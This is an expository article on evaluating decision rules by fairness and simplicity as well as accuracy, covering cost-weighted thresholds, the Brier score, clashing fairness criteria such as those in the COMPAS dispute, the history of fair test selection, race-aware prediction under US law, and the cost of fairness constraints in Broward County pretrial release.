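# Valuing fairness and simplicity alongside accuracy when judging a decision rule

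## What it means to judge a decision rule by more than accuracy

A decision rule is a function that takes a person's recorded features, such as age, income or criminal history, and returns a decision about that person, such as whether to admit them, release them or lend to them. Courts, hospitals, banks and welfare offices use such rules, which range from short checklists to statistical models with hundreds of inputs. Designers usually compare candidate rules by accuracy, the share of people for whom the prediction behind the decision turns out right. Many also care how benefits and mistakes are distributed across groups, and whether the staff applying a rule can follow it. To act on those concerns, they have to include them in the objective, the quantity they use to compare whole rules.

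### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Most decision rules work in two steps. A model gives each person a score, typically the estimated probability of some outcome, and the rule then acts on everyone whose score reaches a threshold. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. It uses US health survey data on 18,000 adults to estimate each patient's probability of having type 2 diabetes from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. The rule recommends screening at a probability of 1.5% or more, because earlier medical research suggests that patients above that level typically benefit. Each patient then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the rule recommends screening and whether the patient has diabetes.

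| | Has diabetes | Does not have diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | true positive | false positive |
| Not screened | false negative | true negative |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the rule selects. The false negative rate is the share of people with the condition whom it misses. Either rate can differ by group. At the 1.5% threshold, for example, the rule missed 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes.

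A utility is a number stating how good each combination of decision and outcome is to whoever judges the rule. Accuracy is itself a utility, equal to 1 when the decision is correct and 0 when it is wrong, so a needless screening counts as much as a missed case. This gives absurd results for diabetes. The 1.5% threshold sends about 85% of patients to screening. If roughly one patient in ten has the disease, about 75 in every 100 are screened needlessly, and the rule's accuracy is about 25%, compared with 90% for a rule that screens nobody.

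Unequal costs move the threshold. Suppose a false positive costs *a*, a false negative costs *b*, and correct decisions cost nothing. For a person whose probability of the outcome is *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a* and not acting has an expected cost of *pb*. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*a* < *pb*, which rearranges to

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

The right-hand side, *c*, is the false positive's share of the two costs. When the costs are equal, *c* is one half, the threshold that maximises accuracy. A threshold of 1.5% implies that a missed case of diabetes is about 66 times as bad as a needless screening. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates from criminal justice that put the cost of a false negative at 2.6 to more than 15 times that of a false positive, which would place the threshold between about 28% and 6%.

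Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, write the same idea as a utility for pretrial detention:

*u*(*d*) = E[*d*(*X*) (*p*(*X*) − *c*)].

Here *d*(*X*) is the probability that the rule detains a defendant with features *X*, *p*(*X*) is the probability that this defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and *c* is the cost of a detention measured in crimes prevented. Each detention adds *p* − *c* to the total, so the best rule detains a defendant exactly when *p* exceeds *c*. The formula makes the simplifying assumptions that all violent crimes are equally costly and that detention costs the same for everyone. It also leaves out any long-run effects of detention.

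These ideas aren't new, but researchers still often judge decision rules by accuracy. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the evaluation methods in 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the three, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classification used accuracy.

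### Judging the probabilities themselves

Designers often have to choose a model before anyone has settled the threshold, or on behalf of users who will set different ones. In that position they can judge the scores directly, as probability forecasts. The standard measure comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating something other than what they believed. The Brier score in its usual modern form is the average of (*y* − *s*)², where *s* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. (Brier's own version also adds the squared error for the event not happening, which doubles every figure.)

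Honesty pays under this score for a simple algebraic reason. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster states *s*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *p*)*s*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*s* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the forecaster, and it vanishes at *s* = *p*.

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) prove in *Threshold Choice Methods* that the Brier score is the average loss from decisions across all possible thresholds. The proof assumes that the cost share *c* takes every value between 0 and 1 with equal weight, that the user always sets the threshold at *c*, and that the loss is 2*c* for a false positive and 2(1 − *c*) for a false negative. A person with score *s* who does not have the outcome is a false positive at every threshold below *s*, and adding up 2*c* from 0 to *s* gives *s*². A person who does have the outcome is a false negative at every threshold above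 *s*, and adding up 2(1 − *c*) from *s* to 1 gives (1 − *s*)². These are the squared errors that the Brier score averages.

Averaging a model's loss over all possible thresholds can include many that no one would use. Doctors who prescribe tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer disagree about the right risk threshold, but only between roughly 1.66% and 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four risk models on breast cancer data. One of them, which they had tuned around a 2% threshold, had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. But it had the lowest loss of the four when averaged over the range that doctors dispute. How users set the threshold also matters. In an example from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, the model with the better Brier score (0.24 against 0.33) was worse when users stopped reading the scores as probabilities and used them only to rank people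 and select a fixed share.

### Putting a price on gaps and on complexity

Accuracy, expected utility and the Brier score all add up results over individuals, without regard to which group a person belongs to or how complicated the rule is. The simplest way to bring those matters in is to subtract them at a price:

objective = accuracy − λ × gap − κ × complexity.

A utility that counts some errors as worse than others can replace accuracy. The gap is usually the absolute difference between two groups in some rate, such as the share selected. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) allows it to be a difference in average benefit instead, because the same decision can help one person and harm another. For example, a treatment with severe side effects is good for a patient who has the disease and bad for one who does not. Complexity might be the number of inputs or steps. The weight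 λ represents how much accuracy the judge of the rule would give up for a smaller gap, and κ how much for a shorter rule.

Take two rules. Rule A has an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.20 and 12 inputs; rule B has an accuracy of 0.78, a gap of 0.08 and 3 inputs. Let each input cost 0.001, so that an input has to add a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy to earn its place. The objective then comes to

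A: 0.80 − 0.20λ − 0.012 = 0.788 − 0.20λ

B: 0.78 − 0.08λ − 0.003 = 0.777 − 0.08λ.

B scores higher when 0.12λ exceeds 0.011, which means λ must be above about 0.092. Someone with that weight would give up a little under a tenth of a point of accuracy to close the gap by one point. Without a penalty on inputs, λ would have to exceed 0.167, so a modest preference for simplicity nearly halves the weight on fairness needed to prefer B. If the penalty is above roughly 0.0022 per input, B scores higher even for a judge who gives the gap no weight.

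Existing systems contain versions of each term. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) describes a score that puts accuracy and fairness on a common scale and averages them with a weight the user picks. *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making* (2019) also sets the trade-off with one parameter, and the user controls complexity by limiting the tree's depth. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) penalizes each if-then rule in a list but caps the gap. This cap is a fairness constraint, which excludes any list whose gap is too large, however accurate the list is. With a cap of 0.10, rule A is excluded; with a cap of 0.20, both rules qualify, and A wins on accuracy and length together. Aïvodji and colleagues tighten the cap step by step to approximate what economists call a fairness-accuracy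 frontier, the set of rules that no other rule beats on both error and gap.

Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues from first principles for adding the terms up rather than multiplying them or combining them in some other way. Kinney imagines one evaluator for each measure, who cares about that measure alone, and supposes that the results of using a rule are uncertain. The main premise is that if every evaluator is indifferent between two gambles over the results, the gambles should count as equally good overall. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the overall value is a weighted sum of the evaluators' utilities. Kinney leaves the weights to deliberation, since the theorem does not supply them.

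The premise is open to dispute. Suppose one gamble is a coin toss between a rule that is both accurate and fair and a rule that is neither, and another is a coin toss between an accurate, unfair rule and an inaccurate, fair one. An evaluator who cares only about accuracy or only about fairness has an even chance of a good result in both, so the premise makes the gambles equally good. But a person who thinks accuracy is worth little without fairness would prefer the first. Kinney considers a related objection from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, that one of two such gambles may risk leaving somebody very badly off, and answers that the evaluators are imaginary, so nobody is wronged. That is a fair answer to a complaint about persons, but it does not help someone for whom the two values interact. Kinney allows such a person to add a further utility that depends on both measures, but the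 more terms of that kind the sum contains, the less its additive form rules out. The three-part objective also treats the twentieth point of gap as exactly as bad as the first, which does not follow from Harsanyi's theorem but is a reasonable default for comparing rules that are not far apart.

### Three standard fairness measures and why they clash

The objective must specify which gap between groups it measures, and the choice matters because the usual criteria require different things. Calibration means that scores are correct as probabilities within every group, so about 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. Equal selection rates means that the rule acts on the same share of each group. Equal error rates means that the false positive and false negative rates are each the same in every group.

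The best-known clash concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Reporters at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled high risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of those labeled high risk in each group went on to reoffend. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true, and that equal reliability made the disparity ProPublica found hard to avoid.

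Some arithmetic shows why. In Chouldechova's data 51% of black defendants reoffended and 39% of white defendants did. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool catches 65% of reoffenders in each group and that 60% of its high-risk labels are right in each group. Among 1,000 black defendants, 510 reoffend and the tool catches about 332 of them. For 60% of the labels to be right, another 221 must go to people who do not reoffend, which is 45% of the 490 such people. The same steps for 1,000 white defendants give 169 wrong labels among 610 people, or 28%. In general, with *p* for the group's base rate (the share who have the outcome), PPV for the share of labels that are right, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates,

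FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If *p* differs between groups but PPV does not, FPR and FNR cannot both be equal across groups unless the tool makes no false positives.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for risk scores. They considered three conditions, which were calibration, equal average scores across groups among people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups among people who do not. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Even satisfying them approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that if base rates differ by 12 percentage points and a calibrated score differs from the actual outcome by 0.4 on average, a suitably weighted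 average of the two group differences in average score must be at least 0.048.

Equal selection rates are also hard to combine with equal error rates or calibration. A group with base rate *p* has a selection rate of *p* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*) × FPR. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their selection rates can match only when the rule selects people with and without the outcome equally often, which makes it no better than a lottery. A calibrated score averages to the base rate in each group, so when base rates differ, a single threshold will select equal shares only by coincidence. In the diabetes example, 76% of White patients and 93% of Asian patients have a risk above 1.5%. To screen 85% of each group, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues had to lower the threshold to about 1% for White patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients.

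Calibration and equal error rates can be partly reconciled. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) asks for calibration from the scores and equal error rates from the decisions based on them. Because these are two separate outputs, the theorems no longer rule out having both. Otherwise, the choice of criterion has to depend on how the rule is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that only triggers a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means someone is held needlessly, and calibration for a score that a physician compares with a single threshold.

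### Past decisions as evidence

Whatever the objective, analysts have to estimate it, usually from observational data, meaning records of decisions that were not assigned at random. The first difficulty is that some outcomes are missing. A court never learns whether a detained defendant would have come back for trial, so the records show that outcome only for people whom judges released. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that it arises wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out. The second difficulty is confounding. Judges see things that the records omit, such as a defendant's manner or a relative in the courtroom. If they release only the more promising of the defendants who look risky on paper, the outcomes of those released will make the whole group look safer than it is.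 *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats confounding as a separate problem that makes missing outcomes harder to correct for. Missing outcomes also affect some fairness measures more than others. As *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, an analyst can check for equal selection rates directly from the records, because those rates involve no outcomes, but error rates depend on outcomes that are missing for everyone the earlier decision-maker turned away. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only by assuming that release was as good as random among people with the same recorded features and that everyone had some chance of release. Where judges knew more than the records show, the data yield a range of estimates.

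## Selecting students and employees: putting a value on each outcome by group

Much of the early work on fair decision rules concerned tests for college places and jobs. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by employers and by universities that receive federal funds, and psychologists began to ask what would make the use of a test fair. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the dispute that followed. Between 1968 and 1976, researchers proposed several fairness rules that generally could not all hold at once. Some then stopped looking for a definition of fairness and instead put a value on each outcome for each group.

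### Rival rules for fair selection

In 1968, T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service defined test bias in terms of prediction errors. Suppose a college uses one formula to predict every applicant's grades from test scores. The test is biased with respect to a group if the predictions are consistently too high or too low for its members. The remedy is to fit a separate formula for each group and admit the applicants with the highest predicted grades. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they earned.

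Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass (1971) looked instead at an applicant's chance of reaching a pass mark, such as graduating or doing the job adequately. Under their rule, an employer sets the same minimum chance of success for every group. Robert Thorndike objected that same year that rules focused on predicted performance don't account for how many people in each group could succeed. He wanted each group's selection rate to be proportional to its success rate. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, their selection rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80.

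In *Bias in Selection* (1973), Cole argued that applicants who could succeed should have the same chance of selection whatever their group, which in current terms means equal false negative rates. Cole also worked through an example in which 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. A given test score predicts the same performance in both groups, but minority scores are lower on average, and 31% of minority applicants would succeed, compared with 50% of majority applicants. The last row of the table below uses a rule from Richard Darlington (1971), who proposed stating any preference openly by counting a minority applicant's performance as some number of points higher. Cole set that number at half a point. The last two columns follow from Cole's cut-off scores.

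| Rule | Minority selected | Majority selected | Lowest chance of success accepted, minority | Lowest chance of success accepted, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted performance (Cleary), or one minimum chance of success (Einhorn and Bass) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| Selection in proportion to success (Thorndike) | 13.3% | 21.6% | 52.5% | 67.4% |
| Equal chances for those who would succeed | 16.4% | 20.9% | 49.5% | 68.0% |
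| Half-point preference (Darlington) | 20.0% | 20.0% | 46.3% | 68.6% |

Under the rule in the first row, a minority applicant who would succeed has roughly a 10% chance of a place, and a majority applicant who would succeed has about 37%. Cole's rule makes it 32% for both. The difference grows when the test is a poor predictor for the minority group, because even a high score is weak evidence of success and few applicants qualify. In another of Cole's examples, neither Cleary's rule nor Einhorn and Bass's admits any minority applicants, although 15.9% of them would succeed. Cole thought the institution should bear the consequences of its bad predictor. Those consequences were modest in these examples. The largest drop in the share of selected applicants who succeed was from 88% under Einhorn and Bass's rule to 81% under Cole's.

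In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick examined nine such rules. According to Roach's (1984) review for the US Air Force, *Decision-Theoretic Approach to Personnel Selection*, they judged the rules that equalize some ratio between groups, including Thorndike's and Cole's, to be internally contradictory. Each rule has a counterpart for rejection that sounds just as fair. If selection should be proportional to success, then by the same reasoning rejection should be proportional to failure. In Cole's example, 69% of minority applicants and 50% of majority applicants would fail, so the minority rejection rate would have to be 1.38 times the majority rate. To reject 400 applicants, the college would have to reject 74% of the majority applicants and 103% of the minority applicants, which is impossible.

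The mirror image of Cole's rule gives everyone who would fail the same chance of rejection. The charge of contradiction is weaker here, because Cole had a reason to treat the two cases differently. A person who could have succeeded has a complaint when the college turns them away, but a person who would have failed has no similar claim to a place. Someone who accepts that reason can hold Cole's rule without its mirror image. Petersen and Novick did not make this charge against Cleary's rule or Einhorn and Bass's, which they saw as compatible with maximizing expected utility.

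### Utilities and cut-offs

Gross and Su (1975) and Petersen (1976), in *An Expected Utility Model for “Optimal” Selection*, offered a replacement. The institution assigns a utility to each outcome in each group and picks the rule with the highest expected total. In their threshold utility model, only success or failure at a pass mark counts. Let *S* be the utility of admitting someone who succeeds, *F* the utility of admitting someone who fails, and *R* the utility of a rejection. Comparing expected values, as with the costs of errors in the previous section, shows that the institution should admit an applicant with a chance of success *p* when

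*p* > (*R* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

If success is worth 1, failure −1 and rejection 0, the cut-off is 1/2. Suppose the college values each admission from a disadvantaged group at an extra 0.4. For that group, success is then worth 1.4 and failure −0.6, so the cut-off drops to 0.6/2, or 0.3. If the college instead adds 0.5 for each success from the group and nothing for a failure, success is worth 1.5 and failure −1, so the cut-off is 1/2.5, or 0.4.

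When places are scarce, the college ranks applicants by expected utility and admits from the top until the places run out. The two kinds of bonus then have different effects. An applicant's expected utility is 2*p* − 1 without a bonus and 2*p* − 0.6 with the admission bonus, so the disadvantaged group's cut-off is always 0.2 below the other group's. With the success bonus, expected utility is 2.5*p* − 1, so the disadvantaged group's cut-off is four fifths of the other group's. If competition raises the other group's cut-off to 0.7, the disadvantaged group's cut-off is 0.5 under the admission bonus and 0.56 under the success bonus.

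The same arithmetic gives the bonus for minority admissions that each of the older rules implies. In the table, Thorndike's rule sets the minimum chance of success 14.9 percentage points lower for minority applicants than for majority applicants. A college that values success at 1 and failure at −1 would produce the same gap by adding about 0.30 for each minority admission. Cole's rule corresponds to a bonus of about 0.37, and the half-point preference to about 0.45. But these figures hold only for this pool of applicants. In another of Cole's examples, where equal shares of the two groups would succeed, Thorndike's and Cole's rules both imply a bonus of zero. A college that follows either rule therefore changes how much it values a minority admission whenever its applicants change, probably without noticing. That seems a better argument for stating utilities than the charge of contradiction.

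A pass mark assigns the same value to admitting a student who barely graduates and one who excels. Gideon Mellenbergh and Wim van der Linden (1981) let the value rise linearly with performance. Admitting someone who achieves performance *y* is worth *b*(*y* − *d*) + *a*, where *b* is the value of each further point, *a* is a bonus for the applicant's group, and *d* is the level at which admission breaks even without the bonus. If rejection is worth 0, the college should admit anyone whose predicted performance exceeds *d* − *a*/*b*. (Their model also lets the value of a rejection depend on performance.) With a break-even grade average of 2.0, a value of 1 per point and a bonus of 0.3, the cut-off for the group is a predicted average of 1.7. Darlington's preference amounts to such a bonus, and with no bonus the rule is Cleary's.

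### Who sets the values

A college that adds a bonus needs a reason for it. Dawes and Eagle, in *Multivariate Selection of Students in a Racist Society*, presented in 1975, pointed to the harm that follows when a campus has few minority students, graduate students and professors. Minority graduates are scarce in important positions and high-status occupations, minority earnings stay lower, and minority children grow up with fewer prestigious role models. Most of the benefits of reducing these harms go to people other than the applicant, so a prediction of the applicant's grades does not capture them. The benefits also depend largely on students finishing their degrees. On that reasoning, much of the bonus should be given for success rather than for admission, which raises the cut-off in the example above from 0.3 to 0.4.

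Critics at the time doubted that testing specialists should choose such numbers. Darlington wrote that policymakers should decide how much preference to give, in view of social and historical factors that no formula can capture. Lee Cronbach, a leading theorist of testing, warned that utility theory "cannot be expected to crank out a just answer". As Roach describes, Cronbach also separated the employer's interest from those of applicants and their groups. An employer may want the fewest failures, while an applicant may just want the job, so a total expected utility means little until someone specifies whose utilities it includes.

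These objections concern who chooses the values, which the model does not specify. It does require, in Petersen and Novick's words, "an explicit public statement of utilities for each subpopulation". A governing board can debate a bonus of 0.4 more easily than a choice between Thorndike's ratio and Cole's. It may also be less willing to publish the bonus, since rejected applicants could then see exactly how much their group counted against them. Petersen and Novick answered their critics by restating their position with more conviction. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that work on numerical definitions of test fairness nevertheless seems to have stopped almost immediately after 1976. Looking back in 2001, Cole found that the field had produced no generally agreed way to tell whether a test is fair.

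### Change the threshold and keep the prediction

Four decades later, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) returned to the expected-utility approach in *Algorithmic Fairness*. They argue that a preference for fairness should change only how an institution uses its predictions of performance, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups, and not how it makes those predictions.

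Suppose a college cares about the later grades of the students it admits and also about how many come from a disadvantaged group. If it admits 50 students from that group, it does best by taking the 50 with the highest expected grades, however much it values diversity. The same holds for any other number. The weight on diversity therefore determines how far down each group's list of applicants the college goes, while the order of the list depends only on predicted performance. A less accurate prediction can only make that order worse. By this argument, the college should use every input that improves the prediction, including race, even if it wants to favor the disadvantaged group.

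Adding race to a model can improve the order within a racial group when the parts of a record that best predict college grades differ between groups. Suppose that test scores predict college grades well for white students, while high school grades are the better guide for black students. A race-blind model has to use one set of weights for everyone, and when most students are white, those weights mainly fit the white students. The model will rank a black applicant with high test scores and middling high school grades above one with the reverse, so a college choosing between them will pick the one likely to earn lower college grades. If black students instead earned college grades a fixed amount lower than white students with the same record, adding race would lower the predictions for all black applicants equally. Their order would stay the same, and a separate threshold could undo the shift.

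*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the figures from the admissions study that supports the argument. The data come from a US government survey that followed a national sample of eighth graders from 1988 to 2000. The researchers kept 4,274 white and 469 black students who had attended a four-year college. They used high school records such as grades, courses and test scores to predict each student's chance of a college grade average below 2.75 (roughly "mostly B's"). About 18% of the white students and 31% of the black students had averages below that mark. The researchers then simulated a college that admits half of the students, and varied the number of black students admitted by working down a separate list for each race.

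The researchers compared three prediction models. The first ignored race. The second also left race out of the prediction, but used inputs adjusted beforehand so that black and white students had the same averages. The third used race directly. When the researchers held the share of admitted students with low grades at 14%, black students made up 7% of the class under the race-blind model, 11% under the adjusted one and 19% under the race-aware one. The race-blind model made large errors for some black students, placing them in the second-riskiest tenth of applicants when the race-aware model correctly placed them in the safest tenth.

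A class that is 19% black is close to the maximum possible here, because black students are 9.9% of the sample and can make up at most 19.8% of a class half its size. If the simulated applicants match the sample, such a class includes about 450 of the 469 black students. A college that turns away so few of them gains little from ranking them well, so the comparison is better evidence that using race helps than of how much it would help a college with a lower target. The sample also includes only people whom some college had already admitted, and with only 469 black students, any pattern estimated separately for them is uncertain.

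### When the record of success is itself biased

The argument so far assumes that the data record the outcome the institution cares about. An employer may want productive workers but have only managers' performance reviews, and the managers may be prejudiced. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, extend the result to this case. Their planner, an imagined decision-maker who acts for society, chooses whom to admit or hire so as to maximize

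Σ *ψ*(*g*) × *θ*(*g*, *w*) × *t*(*g*, *w*) × *P*(*g*, *w*),

where the sum runs over all groups *g* and all combinations *w* of other characteristics. *P* is the share of the population with that group and those characteristics, *t* is the probability that the rule selects them, and *θ* is their average true outcome, such as productivity. The welfare weight *ψ* states how much a good outcome in one group counts relative to the same outcome in another. The rule can select only a fixed share of the population.

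The planner does best by ranking people on *ψ* × *θ* and selecting from the top. If a disadvantaged group has a weight of 1.25 and everyone else has a weight of 1, the group's threshold on *θ* is four fifths of everyone else's. The success bonus of 0.5 in the earlier example had the same effect when places were limited, because it also multiplied the value of each applicant's chance of success by 1.25.

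Because *θ* is unknown, the planner has to infer it from the reviews. Rambachan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the planner can do this in two steps without losing anything. The planner first predicts the reviews as accurately as possible, using every available characteristic, and then corrects the predictions according to what they believe about the bias. Suppose the planner believes that managers give good reviews to only 80% of the women who deserve them and to no women who do not. A woman with a predicted 48% chance of a good review then has a 60% chance of being productive. The planner should use even badly biased reviews, unless they believe that learning about reviews would teach them nothing about productivity.

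The correction is the weak point, because the planner cannot tell from the reviews alone whether women are less productive or their managers are less generous. Either would produce the same records. More reviews would not help, so the planner has to base the size of the correction on beliefs or on evidence from elsewhere. A lower threshold for women is enough if managers underrate all women by the same proportion, since the order among women stays the same. But if managers underrate mothers more than other women, the planner has to reorder the list. The planner's preference for equity still does not change the prediction, as the theorem states, but beliefs about bias can change the ranking.

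A model that uses group membership can sometimes correct for bias by itself, if the bias is in an input and the outcome is not biased. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that predicts future sales from past sales and managers' ratings. The ratings are informative for men, but prejudiced managers give every woman the lowest rating. A model without gender must treat a low rating the same way for everyone, so it underestimates women's future sales. With gender included and enough data, the best-fitting model gives the ratings no weight for women.

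### Who controls the rule, and what the law permits

All of this assumes that the person who values equity also chooses the rule. In that case, dropping an input such as an admissions essay only throws information away. But if someone else chooses the rule, a regulator who values equity and can only limit the rule's inputs may have good reason to ban one.

Fairness in this result is also defined by who gets in. Many people believe that two applicants with identical records should receive the same decision whatever their race. Group thresholds and race-aware predictions both violate that principle by design. The theorem is not an argument against the principle, because the planner's objective gives it no weight.

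US law now largely enforces that principle in admissions. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the race-conscious admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. A college may not favor an applicant because of race. It may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, if it ties this to the applicant's character or abilities and treats the applicant as an individual. The Court did not rule on military academies. The decision plainly rules out separate thresholds by race. It almost certainly rules out race-aware predictions too, because they would give two otherwise identical applicants different scores. Employers have faced an explicit ban since the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids them to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, by race, color, religion,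 sex or national origin.

Without group thresholds, the theorem no longer applies, and a preference for equity can change the score used to rank applicants. A college that values diversity but cannot use race has to estimate group membership from the rest of the file. With the same admission bonus of 0.4, an applicant who has a 60% chance of success and, judging by the file, a 10% chance of belonging to the disadvantaged group has an expected value of 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24. An applicant with a 50% chance of success and a 70% chance of belonging to the group has an expected value of 0 + 0.28 = 0.28, so the college prefers the second applicant. The score now gives weight to traits such as neighborhood because they indicate race, whether or not they predict success.

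Fryer, Loury and Yuret (2006) used data on students at several selective colleges to compare affirmative action that uses race directly with a color-blind version that uses traits correlated with race. They estimate that going color-blind lowers student performance in the short run by about as much as ignoring standardized test scores would. The legality of the color-blind version is also contested. In February 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to a selective Virginia high school that had adopted race-neutral criteria partly to diversify its intake, which left a ruling in the school's favor in place. But Justice Department guidance from July 2025 treats neutral criteria as unlawful when an institution chooses them as stand-ins for race.

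Colleges can use this approach more easily if they value something other than race for its own sake. In Rambachan and colleagues' model, the welfare weights can depend on any recorded characteristic, and the thresholds then vary with that characteristic. A college that wants more students from poor families can set a lower threshold for them without changing its predictions of their grades. It can also keep race out of its decisions and still compare the results by race afterwards. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the *California Law Review*, warns that discarding demographic information makes bias harder to detect.

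Class-based preferences do not reliably reproduce the results of race-based preferences. Georgetown CEW, a research center on education and work, simulated admissions at selective colleges under a ban on using race. Class-based preferences could recover some of the existing enrollment shares of Black and Hispanic students, and in some versions match or slightly exceed them, but they could not do so for American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students.

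## Pretrial release in Broward County: what a fairness constraint costs

A college that sets a lower threshold for one group has put a value on admitting or graduating that group's members. A court can end up with separate thresholds without naming any value if it requires some rate, such as the share of defendants it detains, to be equal across races. Records from Broward County, Florida, show how this happens and what can be lost as a result.

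The county uses COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the 2016 article that began the public dispute, describes how the tool produces a score from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions. Defendants answer some of the questions, and criminal records supply the other answers. None of the questions is about race. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score above low as a prediction that the defendant will reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. By those definitions, the tool wrongly flagged 44.9% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 23.5% of the white ones. It rated 28.0% of the black defendants who did reoffend as low risk, compared with 47.7% of the white ones.

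### From one threshold to two

Corbett-Davies and colleagues asked how much public safety a court would give up to close gaps like these. They start from the utility in the first section, where each detention adds *p* − *c*. Here *p* is the defendant's risk of committing a violent crime if released, and *c* is the number of violent crimes a detention must prevent, on average, to be worthwhile. If *c* is 0.2, the court will detain up to five people to prevent one violent crime, so it does best by detaining everyone whose risk is above 20%, whatever their race.

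They then look for the best rule under each of three constraints. The first requires the court to detain the same share of black and white defendants. The second requires equal shares only among defendants who would not commit a violent crime (equal false positive rates), and the third requires them among defendants with a similar number of prior convictions. In each case the best rule still detains people above a risk threshold, but the threshold now differs by race. Under the third constraint, it also differs with the number of prior convictions.

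If the court must detain the same share of each group, say 30%, it prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest 30% of each. When one group has a larger share of high-risk members, the risk threshold for detention differs between the groups.

The proof for equal false positive rates relies on swaps. Suppose a rule detains ten people with a 10% risk and releases fifteen people from the same group with a 40% risk. Releasing the ten removes nine false positives on average, and detaining the fifteen adds nine, so the group's false positive rate stays the same. But the court now prevents five more violent crimes and detains five more people, which is a gain whenever a prevented crime is worth more than a detention. Swaps of this kind are possible under any rule that does not use a threshold.

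### The price inside a constraint

A little algebra gives the group thresholds for equal detention rates. Let A be the group with the higher detention rate under a single threshold, B the other group, and *m* and *n* their shares of all defendants. Subtract from the utility a charge of *k* times the difference between A's detention rate and B's, and raise *k* until the best rule has no difference left. (In optimization theory, *k* is the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint.) Among 1,000 defendants, one more detention in A raises A's rate by 1/(1,000*m*), so its share of the charge is proportional to *k*/*m*. A detention in B narrows the difference and earns a credit of *k*/*n*. The court should then detain a defendant when

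group A: *p* > *c* + *k*/*m*

group B: *p* > *c* − *k*/*n*.

The smaller group's threshold moves further, because each of its members has a larger effect on its rate.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention 20% for black defendants and 10% for white defendants as an example of such thresholds. Black defendants make up about 57% of their sample and white defendants 43%. With those shares, the thresholds imply that *c* is about 0.157 and *k* about 0.025. At these values, a court deciding on 1,000 defendants accepts about 0.25 additional violent crimes for each percentage point it takes off the detention gap. The last swap it makes to narrow the gap releases a black defendant with a 20% risk and detains a white defendant with a 10% risk, so ten such swaps lead to one additional violent crime on average.

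Only mistaken detentions count toward the false positive rate, so requiring equal false positive rates makes the penalty for detaining someone proportional to 1 − *p*, the chance that the detention is a mistake. In group A the court detains when *p* − *c* > *q*(1 − *p*), which gives a threshold of (*c* + *q*)/(1 + *q*). Here *q* is *k* divided by the share of all defendants who belong to A and would not commit a violent crime. For group B the threshold is (*c* − *r*)/(1 − *r*), with *r* defined the same way for B.

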